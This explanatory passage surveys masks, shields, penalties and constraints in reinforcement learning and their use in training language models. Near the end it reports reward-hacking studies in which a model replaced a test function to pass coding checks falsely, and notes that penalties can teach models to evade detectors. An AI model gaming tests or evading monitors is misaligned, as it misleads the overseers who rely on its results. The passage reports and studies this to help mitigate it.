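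The proof covers networks whose last layer works on fixed features, and it requires those features to be similar in the two places. Zabounidis and colleagues measured correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 in real networks, so the similarity requirement is plausible. The argument requires only that the action be a poor choice in the corridor, so it also applies when the action is possible there. A chess program that usually loses after giving up its queen could therefore learn to avoid the sacrifice even in positions where the sacrifice would win.

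A mask stops the agent from choosing invalid actions, but the agent may have to work without one later. One solution is to train with the mask and also teach the network to predict which actions are valid. In the games tested, agents that relied on these predictions scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 for agents that still had the true mask.

Designers who can't list the invalid actions in advance usually penalise them instead of ruling them out. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) objects that this mixes two kinds of information. Whether a state permits an action is fixed, so an agent could in principle record it after one attempt, while rewards can vary by chance. A penalty makes the agent learn whether the action is permitted by averaging noisy rewards, which takes many more attempts.

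### Checking actions against a rule

Some actions break no rule immediately but make breaking one later unavoidable. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called a shield that works out such consequences in advance.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds each time it switches.

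The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. With the fastest inflow and no outflow, three seconds would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, but a tank starting at 94 would fill up. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve were closed for three seconds.

To decide which actions a shield should block, a program treats the task as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the designer's model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force the agent to break the rule, so it restricts the agent as little as the rule and the model permit. If the model is wrong, the shield is no longer guaranteed to prevent violations.

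The designer can put the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent is a mask, since it supplies a list of safe actions. One placed after the agent replaces unsafe choices with safe ones, and the designer has to decide what reward the agent gets for a replaced choice. If the agent gets the reward for the safe action, it never learns to avoid the unsafe one, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also recommend keeping the shield if the agent is penalised for the unsafe choice, because the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy is safe.

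In a 9 by 9 grid with walls and bombs, an unshielded agent with large penalties ended up with less reward than either a shielded agent or an unshielded agent without the large penalties. In a second grid, a shielded agent could submit its three preferred actions in order, and the shield picked the first safe one. The agent found the best path only when it wasn't penalised for the actions the shield rejected.

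Writing the model is the main difficulty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model for a set of grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. One of these worlds has a slippery floor, so a move next to lava always carries some risk. The tool therefore lets the designer set a risk threshold for the shield.

### Limiting the risk of a dead end

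A dead end is a state from which the agent will reach a bad ending whatever it does. Random exploration does badly in tasks with many dead ends and distant rewards, because the agent almost always enters a dead end before it finds a reward. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) limit how often the agent may choose each action, based on the risk that the action leads to a dead end.

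To estimate the risk, the agent learns a second set of action values, Q_D, from a separate reward. As *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) sets it out, this reward is −1 for reaching a bad ending and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Q_D is then minus the lowest probability of a bad ending that the agent can achieve after the action. The limit is

probability of choosing the action ≤ 1 + Q_D

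If an action leads to a bad ending at least 30% of the time, even with the best play afterwards, the agent may choose it at most 70% of the time. It may never choose an action that makes a bad ending certain. This limit makes exploration more productive. It is a weak safety measure, though, because an agent that takes a 30% risk in 70% of its attempts will still fail often.

This kind of limit can distinguish a sacrifice from a blunder. In the sacrifice example, suppose ending an episode with nothing counts as a bad ending. The blunder makes a bad ending certain, so its limit is 0. The agent can still finish after a sacrifice, so the sacrifice has a Q_D of 0 and no limit.

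The result depends on measuring the risk under the best possible play. A beginner that picks at random in state B ends with nothing half the time, so an estimate based on its own play would give the sacrifice a risk of 50%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) similarly criticises an earlier method because it can mistake safe states for dead ends when the agent has explored them too little.

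### When the mask is only an opinion

A designer who believes sacrifices are mistakes could mask them too. The agent would then cash in every time and earn 4 instead of 9. More training wouldn't help, because the agent would never visit B.

A penalty leaves some room for correction because a large enough reward can still make the penalised action worth taking, whereas a masked action stays unavailable whatever the reward. With a penalty of 6 and a reward of 10 for finishing, an agent that plays perfectly cashes in. If the reward were 12, sacrificing would return −6 + 0.9 × 12 = 4.8 and become the best choice again.

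A temporary mask can do less lasting harm than a temporary penalty. If only one action is allowed in state A, its probability is already 100%, so the updates there are zero. Once the designer lifted the mask, a simple agent that stores separate scores for each state would go back to sacrificing half the time. An agent trained for the same time with a penalty of 6 would have learned to avoid the sacrifice and might rarely try it again. Both agents would still have to learn to finish.

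*VAM* (2026) uses changing masks to guide exploration in a language model that plays chess. The prompt lists the moves the model may choose from, and the designer can change the list between attempts at the same position, which can push the model to try moves it would otherwise ignore. The prompt can't stop the model from choosing a move outside the list, so such a move ends the attempt with a fixed penalty.

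Designers can also avoid the problem by writing rules about outcomes. A shield that forbids a chess program from being a queen down rules out every queen sacrifice. A shield that forbids only positions from which the opponent can force a win still allows sound sacrifices, although computing such a shield for a whole game of chess is far beyond any computer.

### How large does a penalty have to be to work as a ban?

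Now suppose the designer objects to the sacrifice itself, perhaps because it means deleting a user's files. The penalty then has to exceed 5, the same gap in value that a penalty based on mistaken advice has to stay below.

The required penalty also changes with the task. If the reward for finishing rose to 20, deleting the files would gain the agent 18 − 4 = 14, and a penalty that worked in testing would no longer be enough. A fixed penalty must exceed the largest gain from the forbidden act in any situation the agent might meet.

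In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate a penalty that is always large enough under certain assumptions. They consider failures such as a robot falling over or a car hitting a pedestrian. A crash can become unavoidable before it happens, because the car is going too fast to stop, so they assume that failure follows within H steps of becoming unavoidable. After the failure, the agent receives a reward of −C at every step forever.

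The most an agent can gain by an unsafe action is the highest reward, r_max, for H steps, followed by the penalties. The least it can get by staying safe is the lowest reward, r_min, forever. Safety is always the better choice if

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ) < r_min / (1 − γ)

which is the same as

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and H = 10. With γ = 0.99, C has to exceed about 0.106 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 at the moment of failure. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent single penalty rises to 18.7, because a distant penalty deters an agent less when it discounts the future more. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the equivalent penalty is about 1,930.

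Thomas and colleagues used this formula with agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ten steps ahead. On four simulated robot tasks, these agents earned at least as much reward as other safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures. They failed more often without the penalty. Raising C reduced failures further but slowed learning.

The formula assumes that actions have predictable effects. In an appendix, the team sketches a version for chance events, in which an action counts as safe if its lowest achievable risk of failure is below p. An unsafe action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound divides by qγᴴ − p, which must be positive for a large penalty to help. But they state that q can't exceed p, which would make the divisor negative. So the bound can work only in tasks where that statement is false and unsafe actions are clearly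 riskier than safe ones.

### Why delay and extra rewards raise the price

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues prove a more general result for predictable systems. If there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take, some finite penalty makes every best policy safe whenever safety is possible. Any larger penalty has the same effect and doesn't change which safe policy is best. In theory, a designer who wants a ban can therefore set an enormous penalty, but they warn that doing so can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems in practice.

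Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It receives reward at a rate of −1 while it is on the shelf and +1 while it is falling, which creates an incentive to jump. At the far end of the shelf the reward is 0, and the robot needs five units of time to get there from the edge. With the discount rate they use, the penalty for hitting the ground has to exceed 4.4 to deter jumping if the fall takes one unit of time, 39 if it takes three and 295 if it takes five. If the robot were penalised as soon as it went over the edge and the episode ended there, a penalty of 1 would be enough. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain.

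Extra rewards can also make a much larger penalty necessary. In another example, a satellite has to reach a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. Any penalty above zero is enough if the only reward is for reaching the orbit and staying there. But if the designer also rewards the satellite for being near the orbit at any speed, it can earn reward while passing through on its way to a failure. The penalty then has to be 111, even though the reward never exceeds 1 per step. A reward that discourages high speeds and thruster use requires a penalty of 136, because the satellite can now receive negative rewards while staying safe, and failing early would end them.

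The theorem applies to exact values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it holds for neural networks, where lowering the value of unsafe states can also change the estimates for safe ones.

### Setting a limit and letting training find the penalty

Some damage is acceptable up to a point. Suppose each sacrifice wears out a part, and the workshop can replace one part for every five episodes. The agent may then sacrifice in at most 20% of episodes, and the best policy is to sacrifice in exactly 20%, for an average return of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

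No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. The agent does best by always sacrificing if the penalty is below 5, and by never sacrificing if it is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture of the two has the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer 20%. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk.

A constrained decision process states the limit directly. The agent maximises its return from the task, subject to a limit on the expected total of a separate cost. A common way to train it is to use a penalty called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and to adjust it after each round of training:

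new λ = λ + step size × (measured cost − limit), or 0 if this is negative

If the agent exceeds the limit, the penalty rises. If the cost is below the limit, the penalty falls. Suppose λ is 4.5, the step size is 1 and the agent always sacrifices. The measured cost is 1 per episode and the limit is 0.2, so the new penalty is 4.5 + (1 − 0.2) = 5.3. If the agent learns the best policy for each new penalty, training continues like this:

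| Round | Penalty | Agent's choice | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | sacrifice | +0.8 |
| 2 | 5.3 | cash in | −0.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | cash in | −0.2 |
| 4 | 4.9 | sacrifice | +0.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 | cash in | −0.2 |

From round 4 onwards, the agent always sacrifices in one round out of five and never sacrifices in the other four. This meets the limit on average over many rounds, but if the designer stops training in a round when the agent always sacrifices, the finished agent will do so every time. Smaller steps bring the penalty closer to 5 but don't stop the alternation.

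With a limit of zero, the multiplier never falls. It rises until the agent stops sacrificing, so occasional sacrifices during exploration keep it rising slowly.

### Are constraints better than fixed penalties?

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should use constraints for anything non-negotiable. It accepts that penalties suit preferences, where a designer is willing to trade one thing for another.

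One of their arguments is that the right penalty may not exist. For example, they minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. With a penalty of c × sin x, any c below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit. Any c above 1 leads to x = 0, which stays well below the limit but gives the worst possible result. An adjustable multiplier found the correct answer for every limit they tried, but only after they damped its updates to stop it oscillating.

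Even when a suitable penalty exists, it can be hard to find. The team trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 came that close. The classifier reached 84% accuracy with the multiplier and 74% with the closest fixed penalty that met the limit. The team acknowledges that a finer search might have found a good penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. The multiplier lengthened a run by only about 5%.

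Their third argument concerns accountability. If a company states that its model must never exceed a certain limit, other people can check whether it does, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

None of the experiments involve reinforcement learning, where the agent's own behaviour determines the data it learns from. Evidence from reinforcement learning is less favourable to constraints. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which penalty methods met the limits and did better than algorithms designed for constraints. In the robot experiments by Thomas and colleagues, agents with a calculated penalty failed less often than agents trained with multipliers, although the agents with the penalty could also look ahead, which gave them an advantage.

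Ramirez and colleagues list further difficulties. Training can oscillate or diverge, and the methods that stabilise it add more settings to tune. The program estimates the cost from limited samples, so the multiplier fluctuates. A model that meets the limit in training may also exceed it in new situations, although fixed penalties have the same weakness.

The most serious drawback for irreversible acts is that the multiplier rises only after the agent has broken the rule. In the sacrifice example, a multiplier that starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and a limit of zero, takes about 50 rounds to pass 5, and an agent that already knows how to finish would delete files in every episode until then. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing the rule directly where the structure of the problem allows it, so that it holds throughout training. A mask or a shield can do this if the designer can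 tell in advance which actions would break the rule.

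## What happens when language models are trained with penalties?

A language model that fixes a program or proves a theorem is an agent too. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next words or command it writes. Researchers often train such models on tasks where a program can check the result. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 if not. This outcome reward follows Sutton and Barto's rule, but it arrives only once, at the end, sometimes after thousands of words or dozens of commands. Designers therefore look for penalties and bonuses to add along the way.

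### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

In group-relative training, the model attempts the same task several times. A program scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average score. The average serves as an estimate of the starting state's value, so the difference is a rough estimate of the attempt's advantage. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation).

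| Scores of four attempts | Average | Differences from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.3 |
| −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When all four fail, a penalty on one creates a difference to learn from, but a penalty on all four cancels out. In the third row, the model becomes less likely to repeat the penalised attempt and more likely to repeat the other three, even though they also failed.

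Many versions also divide the differences by the group's standard deviation. In the third row, this gives about +0.58 for three attempts and −1.73 for the penalised one. A penalty of 0.004 would give the same numbers, because the division removes the scale. Keeping a penalty tiny to be safe therefore gives no protection in groups where the rewards are otherwise equal.

Comparing attempts with each other doesn't stop a penalty from discouraging a worthwhile sacrifice either. Suppose two of four attempts at the sacrifice example cash in, one sacrifices and finishes, and one sacrifices and blunders. Their returns are 4, 4, 9 and 0, with an average of 4.25, so the two sacrifices' differences from the average add up to +0.5. With a penalty of 2 on sacrificing, the returns are 4, 4, 7 and −2, and the average is 3.25. The two sacrifices' differences now add up to −1.5, so the model learns to cash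 in, just as the beginner did.

### Penalties for actions that a program can check

Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training on hard tasks. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use penalties to learn from them. They consider an agent that makes phone calls for a customer. A program can't easily determine whether a call to a bank is going well, but it can detect that the agent is calling outside business hours or has skipped a required identity check.

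One method adds a rule engine, a program that checks each action, and the state in which the model takes it, against fixed rules. If the action breaks a rule, the penalty applies to the words of that action, not to the whole attempt. If the action does something a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it, the model gets a small reward. The method keeps the outcome reward and scales the two kinds of reward separately before adding them, so that neither outweighs the other.

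Li and Shi chose rules that are neutral to the outcome, meaning that breaking one does not decide whether the task succeeds. Their formula for the variance of the scores within a group shows why this matters. If each violation carries a penalty of λ, then

variance of scores = variance of outcomes + λ² × variance of violations − 2λ × covariance of outcomes and violations

When every attempt fails, the variance of outcomes is zero and rewards differ only because of violations. If violations are unrelated to success, the last term is zero on average. But if the attempts that break a rule are also the ones that succeed, the last term is negative, and the penalty cancels part of what the model could have learned about succeeding.

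They tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which the model types real commands into a computer system. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as ones that delete a database. The table gives averages over five training runs of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
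| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between runs, and the agent clearly did not avoid violations by doing nothing. But the model fails nine tasks in ten, so its success rate has little room to fall, and the experiment can't show how many fewer tasks a capable model would complete under the penalty.

The evidence that the full method keeps success high comes from simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks that the researchers built themselves. Models trained on the outcome alone learned to solve these tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode. Models trained with the full method broke rules in very few episodes, and their success rate stayed high.

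In a test on software repair, a larger model fixed almost no bugs under either kind of training. With the outcome reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With the rule engine, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the engine gave credit for running tests and editing code. But the model also made fewer untested edits and repeated failed commands less often, and the engine discouraged those habits only through penalties. The model had therefore learned to work more tidily from groups of failed attempts, though it had not learned to fix the bugs.

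### Four rules, and what happened without them

Li and Shi give four rules for designing such penalties:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Give credit for the permitted action as well as penalising the forbidden one.
4. Make sure that the model sometimes takes the permitted action during training, and that it can't earn the credit by faking it.

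The clearest support for keeping the outcome reward comes from theorem proving with a 30-billion-parameter model. When the only training signal was a penalty for each proof step that the checking program rejected, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid penalties by attempting nothing. Adding a credit for progress rescued one run of three. Every run with a reward and no penalty kept improving.

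The rule about reaching the permitted action is illustrated by a task in which a model had to write to a protected file. The write worked only if the model first read an access list and requested permission. Otherwise the system reported success but did nothing. The model never read the list on its own, so no reward or penalty could teach it to, and every method based on rewards alone ended with no successes. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded every time, including on new cases.

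The researchers also replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement of its actions. The model flagged every violation, but also about 6% of harmless actions. Under this setup, violations stayed at 0.94 per episode and the model solved nothing. Under the fixed rules, there were 0.38 violations per episode and average success was 33%, but the standard deviation was 47 points, which is what one successful run and two failures would give.

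The ban on penalising a lack of progress may be too strict. In the household tasks, the penalty for repeated text came close to breaking this ban but still helped, because agents couldn't avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Li and Shi acknowledge that they found the rules by hand, that the theorem-proving results varied widely between runs, and that none of the tests involved real phone calls. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. The paper is inconsistent about whether the tests on the simpler tasks used three runs or five.

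The paper describes the penalised acts as having no effect on the outcome, but its introduction notes that breaking such rules often makes success more likely in real work. If so, the penalty would often make success less likely, an effect these tests did not measure. The penalty may still be worthwhile, since a customer may object to a call at midnight even if it settles the bill. Because the engine needs only the state and the proposed action, a designer could also use it to block the action outright, as a mask does.

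In an experiment with airline customer service, a general rule required the model to confirm before making certain changes. The rule interfered with the task, and the model soon stopped making those changes at all, so its reward collapsed. Training with rules from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a booking before modifying it, avoided the collapse but did no better on average than training with the outcome reward alone.

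### Length penalties

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, which is slow and expensive. A length penalty discourages both the padding in that text and the reasoning the model needs to get the answer right.

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, compared penalties of different sizes for long correct answers. Their method records the shortest correct answer the model has found so far for each problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record, and a smaller reward r if it is longer. A wrong answer earns 0. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at four values of r and tested it on AIME24, a hard mathematics competition, and on an easier set, MATH-500. Lengths are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

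| Reward for a correct but long answer | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 average length | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% |
| Before training | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% |

With r = 0, a long correct answer scores the same as a wrong one. If a group contains two long correct answers and two wrong ones, all four score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a short correct answer, training makes the long correct answers less likely along with the wrong ones.

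The value of r determines how much long reasoning has to help before it pays. Suppose careful reasoning always exceeds the target length. A long answer then earns r times its chance of being right, and a short answer earns its own chance of being right. Writing the long answer is better when

r > (chance that a short answer is right) / (chance that a long answer is right)

With r = 0.7, long reasoning is worthwhile if it makes success about 1.4 times as likely. With r = 0.5 it has to double the chance of success, with r = 0.3 it has to more than triple it, and with r = 0 it is never worthwhile. As in the sacrifice example, the model accepts a penalty now, for extra words, to get a better answer later. The target length also never increases, so one lucky short guess can make every careful solution to that problem count as too long.

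With r = 0.5, one of the milder penalties, the model kept its original accuracy of 28.8% on AIME24 and used less than half as many tokens. But training can raise accuracy, and Bian and colleagues did not train a matching model without a length penalty. The model with r = 0.7 reached 35.8%, so the r = 0.5 penalty may have lowered accuracy compared with training without a penalty.

A penalty does much less harm when the extra words serve no purpose. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so listing more words could only improve the chance of a match, and the model began to write long lists. They multiplied the reward by a factor that shrank as the list grew beyond the length of the correct one. If the correct list has two words and the model gives six, the strictest version multiplies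 the reward by 0.2 and the mildest by about 0.39.

All three versions of the penalty ended the long lists, and the score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The team still advises against the strictest version because it caused "reward degradation". The long lists had slightly raised the measured score but made the answers harder to read. The penalty therefore corrected the reward here rather than giving the model extra guidance.

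### Penalties that stack

Several small penalties can do as much damage as one large penalty. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) to write social media posts about news articles. Posts that more closely resembled popular ones earned higher rewards, typically between 0.1 and 0.8.

In an early run, the model wrote varied posts for about 80 steps, but after about 100 steps, all eight attempts in a group were the same bare headline and link. Identical attempts produce no update, so once the model reached this point, the rewards did nothing to change it. Krishnan and Evans explain that the model had learned to treat identical answers as safe because they produce no update, but a zero update doesn't reward anything.

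One language model that wrote posts was trained with separate penalties for echoing the prompt, making similar attempts, repeating phrases, producing suspicious patterns and giving empty answers. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3, but together they could reach 0.85, more than the usual reward for a good post. The model began copying its prompt, then its general instructions, and then other familiar phrases. Copying was penalised too, but an original post risked several penalties at once. An original post worth 0.4 that triggered all of them would score −0.45, while a copied prompt worth nothing would score −0.2 or −0.3.

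According to the report, cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The report recommends keeping the combined penalties to no more than half of a typical reward. It describes one project, not a controlled test, and its numbers conflict because it gives 0.85 as both the total that caused the trouble and the total after the cut. If the total was 0.85 after the cut, the repaired system exceeded the recommended limit.

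### Scoring each step by the progress it makes

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that when a model gets feedback on every step of a solution, each step's score should be the change in the chance of reaching the right answer. If the chance was 30% before the step and 20% after it, the step scores −0.1. A step that only restates the question scores 0. This score is an advantage in the reinforcement learning sense, like the ideal penalty in the section on potentials.

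The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. Using the model being trained adds nothing to the outcome reward. Suppose training values each step at Q + αA, where Q is that model's action value, A is its advantage and α is a weight. Since A = Q − V, this equals (1 + α)Q − αV. The value V is the same for every step the model could take next, so it doesn't affect which step training favours. The update is therefore the ordinary one from the outcome reward, multiplied by 1 + α.

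Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model or procedure, which they call a prover. The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong, because one that never succeeds and one that can recover from any mistake would both score every step at 0. One good choice is the original model with K tries, counted as a success if at least one try succeeds. If a single try succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

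Suppose a good step raises the model's own chance of success from 5% to 15%.

| Tries allowed to the prover | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 19% | 48% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 0.006 |

With four tries, the good step stands out nearly three times as clearly. With a hundred, it almost disappears.

In experiments on mathematics problems, adding these scores to the outcome reward made training five to six times more sample-efficient than using the outcome reward alone, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Earlier automatic step scores had raised accuracy by only 1–2%.

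A poor prover can still give bad advice about a sacrifice. For a prover that always blunders in state B, sacrificing is worth 0 and cashing in is worth 4, so its scores favour cashing in by 4. For a model that always finishes, sacrificing is worth 5 more than cashing in. The combined difference is 5 − 4α, so cashing in looks better once α exceeds 1.25. The guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, although Setlur and colleagues present their scores as a kind of potential. Their update credits each step only with its own change in the prover's chances and leaves out the later changes that would cancel a mistaken penalty.

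### What goes wrong when step scores add up

Another common approach is to train a separate model to judge whether each reasoning step looks correct, then add up its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that this made the model's performance collapse early, at training step 25. By training step 80 it averaged about 30 on five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5 before training. Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse, so keeping some outcome reward is not always enough.

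A made-up solution with four steps shows the problem. The judge likes the general thinking at the start and correctly marks down the calculation.

| Step | Judge's score | Sum of scores from here on | Credit based on the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about the problem | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Plan a method | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Calculate, with a mistake | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| State the answer | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

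When rewards are summed, the model learns to think more instead of calculating. If it stopped after the plan, it would earn 1.8 instead of 1.0, and each further paragraph of thinking that scored well would add another 0.9. In the experiments, models did learn to think without solving anything.

Cheng and colleagues instead score a solution by its worst step. All steps up to and including that one receive its score, and later steps receive nothing. Adding good steps therefore doesn't raise the score, and a mistake lowers the credit for every step before it. With this change, the same model averaged 49.3, slightly more than the 48.3 it averaged when trained only on checked answers. Combining the worst-step scores with checked answers on a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3.

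Scoring solutions by their worst step still left some incentives to avoid solving the problem. In the table, stopping after the plan would still score 0.9. Without checked answers, the model eventually began to reply "Thank you." or return nothing, because the judge gave such harmless text a high score. In another version, a faulty baseline penalised solutions for having more steps, so the model wrote everything as one enormous step. The scores from *Rewarding Progress* prevent padding in a different way, since a step that changes nothing gets no reward, however good it looks.

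### Training on wrong answers alone

Li and Shi's theorem prover stopped trying when it received only penalties. Yet Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that a model can learn well from penalties for wrong answers alone. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and ignored the right ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems.

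| Training | Solved in one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with right answers weighted at a tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The two results are compatible because doing nothing avoided the penalty in only one of them. The theorem prover avoided its penalty by not attempting a proof. An empty answer to a mathematics problem is wrong and receives −1, so the model can avoid the penalty only by answering correctly. A reward of −1 for wrong and 0 for right is the usual outcome reward lowered by 1, which changes how the model learns but not which behaviour is best.

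The model chooses each word according to a list of probabilities. Suppose the right answer is 7, and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.3, "2" a probability of 0.15 and everything else 0.05. The table shows which way one update moves the scores behind these probabilities.

| Word | After a penalty for "6" | After a reward for "7" |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
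| 7 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| 2 | +0.075 | −0.045 |
| everything else | +0.025 | −0.015 |

Penalising a wrong answer raises the probability of every alternative in proportion to its existing probability, whereas rewarding a right answer raises only that answer and lowers all the others, including different routes to a correct solution. This explains why training on right answers alone did worst when the model had 256 tries. Penalties also have no effect once the model stops making mistakes, which helps preserve the variety of its answers.

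The method depends on what the model already knows. If its second choice is also wrong, the penalty makes that choice more likely. With 256 tries, the model trained on wrong answers solved no more problems than the untrained one, so training mainly made it better at finding solutions it could already produce. Zhu and colleagues used models with a strong background in mathematics, and a weaker model may have fewer good alternatives. The kind of mistake may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that nearly right answers teach a model more than random wrong ones.

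### Penalise a suspicious attempt or drop it?

Penalising a whole attempt also penalises the good steps within it. A designer can avoid this by dropping the attempt from training, which researchers call screening. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches with Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A flaw in the program that checked the model's code let the model replace the test function with its own version and pass without solving the problem. The designer objects to this regardless of what it achieves, because passing fake tests is not part of the goal.

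*Steering RL Training* reports that, without any countermeasure, the model discovered how to cheat within about 100 training steps and ended up cheating on 79% of test problems. With a perfect detector, penalising the flagged attempts reduced cheating to about 0%, and dropping them reduced it to 0.9%.

Suppose one of four attempts cheats, one solves the problem and two fail, scoring 1, 1, 0 and 0. If a penalty lowers the cheat's score to 0, the average is 0.25 and the cheat gets −0.25, its score minus the average. If the program instead screens out the cheat, the model learns from the other three attempts but gets no signal against cheating. In the experiments, some attempts replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so the detector did not flag them as cheats. These attempts became more common under screening, and outright cheating gradually increased too.

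Screening out attempts did less harm to the model's programming than penalising them, by 2.3% at the same detector accuracy. A detector that makes mistakes will sometimes penalise honest work, and the model can't tell which part of its code caused the penalty. But cheating rose above 20% in four runs with screening and one with penalties. Each setting had only three runs, so these counts are a rough guide.

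Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, followed this up with ten runs per setting and twice as much training. An attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 for passing the tests, and a flagged attempt lost 3. With a detector that was right 90% of the time, an attempt to cheat would earn 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. If the model can solve a fraction s of the problems honestly, an honest attempt earns

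0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3

The last term is the reward lost to false alarms. At a success rate of 35%, honest work earns 1.25 and is clearly better than cheating, but cheating earns more when the success rate is below 20%. As with the sacrifice, whether a penalty works depends on how skilled the model already is.

Easier problems helped partly for this reason and partly because a cheat shares the credit with honest solutions. When every other attempt in a group fails, a single cheat gets all of the credit. Even with no detector, the model learned to cheat in only 60% of runs on the easiest problems, compared with all runs on the hardest.

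The researchers also varied the size and form of the penalty. A penalty of half the reward for a correct solution did not stop the cheating at all. When the penalty was twice that reward and grew in proportion to the detector's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Penalties can also teach a model to evade the detector. For detectors that read the model's internal activity, Wong and colleagues therefore recommend dropping flagged attempts rather than penalising them, although models still learned to cheat in some runs that used this method. When another language model judged the attempts, dropping the flagged ones did not help, but using a more capable judge did.
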